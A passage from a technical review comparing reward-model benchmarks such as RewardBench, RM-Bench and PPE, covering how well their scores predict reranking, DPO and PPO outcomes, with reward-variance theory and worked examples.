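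Three of the 17 reward models are deliberately bad, having been trained on flipped preferences. The worst scores 6.1% on RewardBench 2, far below a random scorer. Its picks have an average grade of 20.8, compared with 48.0 to 56.4 for the other 14 models. No developer would consider using such a model, but including it has a very large effect on the correlation.

| Benchmark | Format | All 17, Pearson | 14 decent models, Pearson | 14 decent models, Spearman |
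|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| PPE, correctness | Probably pairs | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| RewardBench 2 | One correct in four, except Ties | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

With all 17 models included, every benchmark appears to predict reranking results very well. Without the three bad models, the figure for the original RewardBench falls from 0.95 to 0.43, and the figure for RewardBench 2 falls from 0.91 to 0.65. Two pairwise tests, PPE's human preference votes and RM-Bench, stay above 0.8.

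The PPE correctness score may be pairwise accuracy or may come from a best-of-K curve. The set can yield either, and the table labels the column only "PPE (C)". One of the bad reward models performs at about chance on RewardBench 2 and on the human preference pairs, and it scores 52.1% on PPE correctness. That fits pairwise accuracy, where chance is 50%, but a random pick from PPE's pools might also be correct about half the time. The case for pairwise accuracy doesn't depend on this benchmark, since the human preference score is certainly pairwise.

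All 14 models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, eleven of them from versions of Tulu 3 8B, so they aren't independent samples. Even if they were, a correlation of 0.65 across 14 models would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.88, and a correlation of 0.85 would have one from 0.58 to 0.95. The table therefore can't establish that RM-Bench predicts reranking better than RewardBench 2, but it is evidence against the idea that predicting reranking requires four responses per item.

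Benchmark scores are also less reliable for choosing among close competitors. Nine of the 14 models use a Tulu base and were trained partly on Tulu's preference data. Among these nine, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.71 with reranking results. Dropping the weakest model lowers the correlation to 0.35, because the best-of-16 results of the other eight lie within 2.6 points of one another. For the human preference votes, the same step lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.78.

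### Why the benchmarks disagree

Most of the difference between the five benchmarks comes from two reward models. Malik and colleagues trained both from Tulu 3 8B SFT using only the Skywork preference data, a set of 80,000 comparisons that its creators selected to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. The two models get 88.3% and 87.1% on the original RewardBench, close to the best of the group. But their best-of-16 results are 50.0 and 49.2, and only one of the other decent models scores lower.

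| Benchmark | 14 decent models | Without the two Skywork-only models |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Without these models, all five Pearson correlations lie between 0.79 and 0.86, and neither format has a clear advantage. But reward models trained to do well on popular benchmarks are common, so developers can't simply ignore them. A benchmark that overrates them will mislead people who pick the top model on its leaderboard. Malik and colleagues see signs of this on the original RewardBench, whose scores agree less well with RewardBench 2 for outside reward models than for their own.

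The choice of domains is the likely cause for RewardBench 2. The best Tulu 3 8B SFT reward model trained only on Skywork data scores 66.7% overall, compared with 63.5% for the best one trained only on Tulu data. It leads by 22 points on Focus and 7 on safety but trails by 11 on factuality. None of the seven reranking tests covers safety, and Focus scores predicted their results weakly, while factuality scores predicted them best. Because the six domains count equally, the Skywork model's leads on Focus and safety raise its overall score, though they matter little in these reranking tests. A developer who needs a reward model for factual questions would do better to use the factuality score than the average.

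Overlapping prompts may help some of the other benchmarks predict reranking results. RM-Bench takes its chat prompts from AlpacaEval, its maths problems from MATH and its coding problems from an extension of HumanEval, and versions of all three are among the seven reranking tests. PPE correctness shares MATH and IFEval with those tests. RewardBench 2 doesn't have this advantage, because its builders removed any overlap with common evaluations. But overlap can't explain all the differences in correlation. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench uses the same pool of prompts as the original RewardBench, which has the lowest correlation of the five. The human preference votes have the highest, and they come from ordinary users' conversations.

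The quality of the responses could also explain why two sets of pairs built on similar prompts give such different results. Both responses in an RM-Bench pair usually come from GPT-4o, and they often differ only in the error. In many of the original RewardBench pairs, the two responses come from different sources and contain the clues described earlier. The results from the 17 models aren't enough to separate this explanation from the effect of the Skywork data, which may have taught reward models to use those clues.

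Scoring the same items both ways would isolate the effect of the format. Each ordinary RewardBench 2 item contains three pairs, so the same scores could give both pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy for all 113 reward models. RewardBench 2 reports only best-of-4 accuracy. In RMGAP, one metric nearly determined the other. If that also holds here, the two would predict reranking about equally well.

### Why the check needed a weak policy

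Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, but these answered too many of the questions correctly: the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. When nearly all 16 responses to a prompt are right, good and bad reward models both select a correct one, so the result does little to distinguish them. The seven tests also stopped correlating with one another, which suggests that noise accounted for much of the remaining difference between reward models.

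Suppose a weak policy gets 40% of its responses right on every prompt, so a perfect reward model choosing among N = 16 responses would score almost 100%. A reward model that achieves half of the possible gain scores 70%, and one that achieves 70% of it scores 82%. If a strong policy gets 90% right, the same two reward models score 95% and 97%. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference on 500 prompts is about 4.5 standard errors with the weak policy but only about 1.6 with the strong one, so the test can hardly detect the same difference in reward model quality when the policy is strong.

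Malik and colleagues found the correlation of 0.87 in a setting they chose because it separates reward models clearly. With a strong policy and the same seven tests, the correlation would probably be much lower, and the choice of reward model would matter less. This depends on how hard the tasks are for the policy, not on how strong the policy is in general. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the policies that was too strong for Malik and colleagues' tests, and still found correlations of 0.65 to 0.78 on cultural questions.

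A developer with a strong policy would use reranking mainly on problems that the policy often gets wrong. These two checks provide little evidence about that case, because their policies have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. A much stronger model's mistakes on harder problems may be more difficult to detect, and a reward model that reliably catches a small model's arithmetic errors could miss a subtle gap in a long proof. The developer would need to compare the reward models on responses sampled from the policy itself, using problems it often gets wrong.

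Both checks are also limited to N = 16, where a reward model's rarest errors may have little effect. In the earlier example, where rare bad responses received the highest scores, best-of-100 returned a bad one about four times as often as best-of-16. A benchmark that predicts best-of-16 results well could still fail to predict best-of-100 results.

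## Which scores predict reinforcement learning results

Testing a benchmark against reinforcement learning takes far more compute than testing it against reranking, because every reward model needs its own training run. The checks described here cover at most 17 reward models each, compared with 113 in the largest reranking check. In these checks, benchmarks could identify very bad reward models, but no format reliably identified the best of the decent ones. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

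### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues trained one policy with each of nine reward models and had people compare the policies. For each of 8,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 responses. Each reward model scored all 16, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The rejected response was the one at a randomly drawn rank, which was the same for all nine reward models. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena. Over six days in September 2024, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing.

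The table shows the resulting Arena scores, along with each reward model's pairwise accuracy on PPE's correctness set.

| Reward model that labelled the data | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 |
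| None (policy before DPO) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each score has a 95% interval of about 10 points either way. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which means that users would prefer it to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that scored no higher than the one DPO started from.

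Plain pairwise accuracy on PPE's human preference votes predicted these scores best. Frick and colleagues give an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. With nine policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Accuracy on the correctness pairs was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.60 with the Arena scores when recalculated from the rounded figures in the table, and 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

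The human votes probably have an advantage because of the preferences they record. Chatbot Arena users cast both the votes in the test and the votes on the finished policies, and they may reward a pleasant style as well as a correct answer. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the human preference metrics fell slightly, while those with the correctness metrics stayed the same.

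The correctness set allows a fairer comparison of formats, because every metric uses the same pools of 32 responses. Averaged over the five subjects, pairwise accuracy and AUROC predicted the Arena scores better than the maximum, the end score or the error of the best-of-K curve. This is surprising, because the training pairs were labelled by a form of best-of-16 reranking, in which the chosen response was the one the reward model scored highest out of 16. Any large advantage of the best-of-K format should therefore have appeared here.

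Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's weakest areas predicted the result better than its average. They split the human preference votes into six overlapping categories, such as coding, maths and easy prompts, and rescaled the scores in each category to the same mean and spread. They then summarised each reward model by one quantile of its six scores, trying quantiles from the lowest to the highest. Lower quantiles predicted better for nearly every metric, and accuracy reached a correlation of 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. The consistent pattern across metrics is stronger evidence than the rise from 0.77 to 0.80, which is tiny given that only nine policies were compared.

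RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the Arena scores. The team had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, since those are the hardest to tell apart, so the result doesn't show how well RewardBench separates good reward models from bad ones. But it is a reason not to choose a reward model just because it has the highest RewardBench score. The policies trained with the two Skywork reward models both scored slightly below the starting policy. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models trained on Skywork's data also had high RewardBench scores but weak reranking results.

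### What DPO leaves out

DPO on a fixed set of labels avoids some of the main difficulties of online reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the reward model to score. For example, the labels depend only on the order of the scores, so moving all the scores for a prompt closer together without changing their order would not change the training pairs or the resulting policy. In PPO, the same change could slow training considerably.

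Second, the reward model in PPE's experiment scored only responses from the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In online training, the policy shifts towards responses that score highly, so the reward model must judge responses that the original policy would rarely have written. Some of these may score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model, and suggest that the best-of-K metrics could be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

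The experiment is therefore good evidence about labelling data for DPO with one starting policy, but it doesn't rule out that best-of-k accuracy predicts PPO results better than pairwise accuracy does.

### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with the same 17 reward models whose reranking results they had measured. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. The prompts came from the Tulu preference data, and the KL penalty was 0.05. For each reward model, they report the best intermediate version of the policy across several training settings.

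| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, at least some Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, also had the best reranking result of all 17, but PPO training with it raised the policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Training with a reward model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 and had a poor reranking result produced a policy that averaged 60.2. One of the deliberately bad reward models matched the best result from a Llama-based reward model.

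The published scores are enough to calculate how well each benchmark predicts the PPO results. The last column covers only the nine good reward models with a Tulu base and Tulu data.

| Score | Format | All 17 | Without the 3 bad models | The 9 good Tulu models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | One correct in four, except Ties | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
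| PPE, human preference | Pairs | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, correctness | Probably pairs | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Best-of-16 result | Reranking | 0.85 | −0.54 | −0.11 |

RewardBench 2's Pearson correlation with PPO results falls from 0.72 to −0.72 when three reward models that nobody would use are removed. RM-Bench, which is pairwise, also ends at −0.72, so RewardBench 2's best-of-four format doesn't fix the problem. The reward models' actual reranking results have a correlation of −0.54 with their PPO results, so even a benchmark that predicted reranking perfectly would have been a poor guide to PPO here.

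The correlations are negative because the Llama-based and Skywork-only reward models have high benchmark scores and low PPO results, not because a worse reward model trains a better policy. Among the nine good Tulu models, no correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points. Reporting the best version of each policy may have narrowed these differences. The plateau could also reflect the limits of the policy, the prompts or the nine tests, since Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained on the same preference data, scores 60.3.

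Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes later training as well as the pretrained model, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training. Two of the nine good reward models started from the final version of Tulu 3 8B instead of the SFT version, and their policies did just as well, at 59.8 and 59.9. The gap for the Llama-based reward models also persisted with a lower KL penalty of 0.0325. The two Skywork-only models were mismatched because their prompts differed from those used in PPO.

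The evidence for the lineage rule comes from three reward models and one policy. The team didn't run the reverse test, with a Llama policy and Tulu-based reward models, and left out reward models with a different tokenizer because combining them with the policy in PPO is complicated. PPE's DPO results don't fit the rule. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B shares a base family with the policy it trained but gave no improvement, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, gave one of the largest. Lineage may matter less when the reward model only labels a fixed set of responses.

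The reranking results help narrow down what went wrong with the Llama-based models. The responses in that test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based models picked the best ones. They could evidently rank the starting policy's responses well, at least on the test prompts. The problem may be how far apart they scored those responses, or errors on responses that the policy began to write later in training, but the paper reports neither.

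Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from the same lineage as their policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Evaluation design and PPO on maths problems

Other evidence on PPO comes from maths, where RewardMATH predicted the results of optimization far better than RewardBench's maths pairs did. Kim and colleagues used the 16 test designs described earlier to examine which features of a test cause such differences.

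The PPO part of the study used two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 30,000 training problems. The team could train the first policy with ten reward models and the second with nine. It then tested the policies on problems from MATH500 and from a translated Chinese college entrance exam.

As with overoptimization, tests predicted these results poorly when correct and wrong solutions also differed in other ways, such as length. Making the solutions more alike in these other ways improved the predictions.

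Comparing several solutions per problem also helped, but only if the solutions differed in more than style. Kim and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, which turn similar texts into similar lists of numbers. Wrong solutions from different models had an average diversity of 0.0265, compared with 0.0056 for wrong solutions that GPT-4o had only restyled. Tests with restyled solutions predicted downstream results less well, even with the same number of comparisons.

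Kim and colleagues found that, across the 16 test designs, those that correlated more strongly with overoptimization generally also correlated more strongly with PPO results, but the correlation with PPO results fell again for the designs that predicted overoptimization best. The weaker PPO predictions from all-or-nothing scoring fit this pattern. They compare it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

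There is a simpler explanation. The team measured overoptimization entirely through reranking, by letting each reward model pick from up to 1,024 solutions per problem. For a pool of $N$, the KL divergence from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 5.93 for 1,024 solutions. The measure describes how the true reward and the reward model's own score diverge as this number grows. It had an $r^2$ above 0.7 with PPO results, so the two are clearly related. But a test that matches it almost perfectly has become very good at predicting reranking from large pools, which isn't quite what PPO needs. With at most ten reward models per policy, the decline could also be chance.

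The study gives reinforcement learning results only for maths. For code and safety, it compares benchmark scores with the results of best-of-16 reranking, using nine reward models. In both domains, a design with three correct and three wrong responses, averaged over all pairs, had a higher rank correlation with the reranking results than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation, and $r^2$ alone would have hidden the sign.

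### How a perfectly accurate reward model can train slowly

Razin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why good rankings can lead to poor training. A perfect order is enough for reranking, but how much reinforcement learning changes the policy depends on how far each score is from the average. If the responses the policy usually writes all get nearly equal scores, training changes it very little.

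The simplest case is one prompt and a policy with a separate adjustable number, $\theta_y$, for each possible response $y$. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities $\pi(y)$. Let $\bar r$ be the average score of the policy's responses. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly changes that average at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\partial\theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big).$$

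Responses the policy rarely writes therefore contribute little, however extreme their scores are. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient, the vector that each training step follows:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_\pi(r).$$

The quantity on the right is the *reward variance*, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own responses spread around their average. When this variance is close to zero, the gradient must be too.

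Razin and colleagues prove that when low reward variance makes the initial gradient small, the gradient can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If this variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own score.

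However accurate a reward model is, the variance of its rewards can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A, B or C about a third of the time each, and almost never with D.

| Response | Gold reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| D (almost never written) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

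P orders all six pairs correctly, and Q orders five. Both use the full range from 0 to 1, but P uses nearly all of it to separate D from the rest. P is better for reranking because it picks A, while Q picks the slightly worse B.

At the start of training, the policy's average gold reward rises at the rate $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (g(y)-\bar g)(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $g$ is the gold reward. The rate is 0.001 with P and 0.053 with Q, so gold reward initially rises about 53 times as fast with the less accurate reward model. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, the policy would eventually converge to A with P and to B with Q. But developers usually stop after a few passes over the prompts, long before the policy trained with P would catch up.

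Razin and colleagues show that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain, while training with one that misorders almost every pair can achieve it fairly quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, so training makes that response more likely and the order of the rest hardly matters. The time needed depends on how often the starting policy already produces that response.

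Another theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good response A and another only to good response B. A policy that sometimes generates A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes generates B but almost never A, so a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't rank the two correctly for both policies.

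These two results assume a policy with a separate parameter for every response, and all the theorems assume exact gradients. Language models share weights across responses, and training estimates gradients from a limited number of samples. The theory shows that accuracy alone can fail as a criterion, but not how often it fails in practice.

### Testing the theory

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the gold reward. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose pairs came from the policy itself instead of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth was ArmoRM with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale so that differences in variance didn't just reflect different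 units.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

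The team trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. As the theory predicts, training on the squeezed gold reward raised the true gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true gold reward, which has a lower variance than all five trained models. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on an imperfect copy of it levelled off earlier and could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to move less from the starting policy to reach a given gold reward.

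After one pass, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold reward. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

However, the poor result for accuracy on the policy's own responses depends on the squeezed gold reward. Among the five trained reward models, accuracy on these responses has a correlation of 0.999 with the variance, and the two measures rank the models identically. Accuracy on UltraFeedback ranks the five in almost the opposite order. For ordinary reward models, the experiment therefore supports testing on the policy's own responses at least as strongly as it supports measuring variance.

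A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that led to the highest gold reward depended on the policy and wasn't always the most accurate one. Variance alone didn't predict the best reward model any better. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score and the highest variance for every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for this to produce the highest gold reward.

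### Metrics that can detect a small spread

Metrics that use only the order of a reward model's scores cannot detect low reward variance, though listwise metrics can reveal other faults that pairwise ones miss. Shrinking the gaps between scores without changing their order leaves pairwise accuracy, best-of-k accuracy, Kendall's tau and NDCG unchanged. It also leaves gap-weighted accuracy unchanged, because the weights come from the gold reward.

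Metrics that use the scores themselves can reflect how far apart the scores are, but the result depends on which responses are scored. Calibration error uses reward margins, yet it hardly predicted PPO results in Wen and colleagues' comparison. Also, a reward model may score a benchmark's responses far apart but barely separate the responses that a particular policy writes. RewardBench 2's Ties domain has a similar limitation because it compares the spacing of scores on a fixed set of answers.

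Measuring reward variance requires no human labels and no training run. A developer samples several responses to each training prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model and computes the variance for each prompt. To compare reward models, the developer must first put their scores on a common scale, using a broader set of responses. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on the policy's own responses would give every reward model a variance of 1 and erase the differences between them.

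But a reward model that scores at random can also have high variance. The formula for the initial rise in gold reward suggests using the covariance between the score and the gold reward within each prompt, which reflects both spread and correctness. In the example with four responses, the covariance is 0.003 for P and 0.159 for Q, which matches their different training speeds. Unlike variance, covariance requires gold rewards for the policy's responses, which are easy to get for maths and code with checkable answers but expensive for open-ended requests.

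Multiplying all the scores by a constant is not a simple fix for low variance, because it also magnifies the random error in gradients estimated from a few samples. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as without it.

The effect of a small spread should also depend on the training algorithm. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which largely cancels the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor. In a group containing A, B and C, P's advantages become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and Q's become 0.58, 0.83 and −1.41. The initial rise in gold reward is then almost the same for both, at 0.122 for P and 0.131 for Q. With a real reward model, dividing by a small standard deviation would also amplify any noise in the scores, so the cancellation would help less than it does in this example.

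Razin and colleagues say their conclusions also hold for GRPO. However, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, accuracy on the policy's own responses is more likely to predict the results than it is under RLOO. Testing this would require GRPO runs with a dozen or more reward models under the same settings. *You Only Judge Once* compared only two reward models with GRPO, and their training settings differed.
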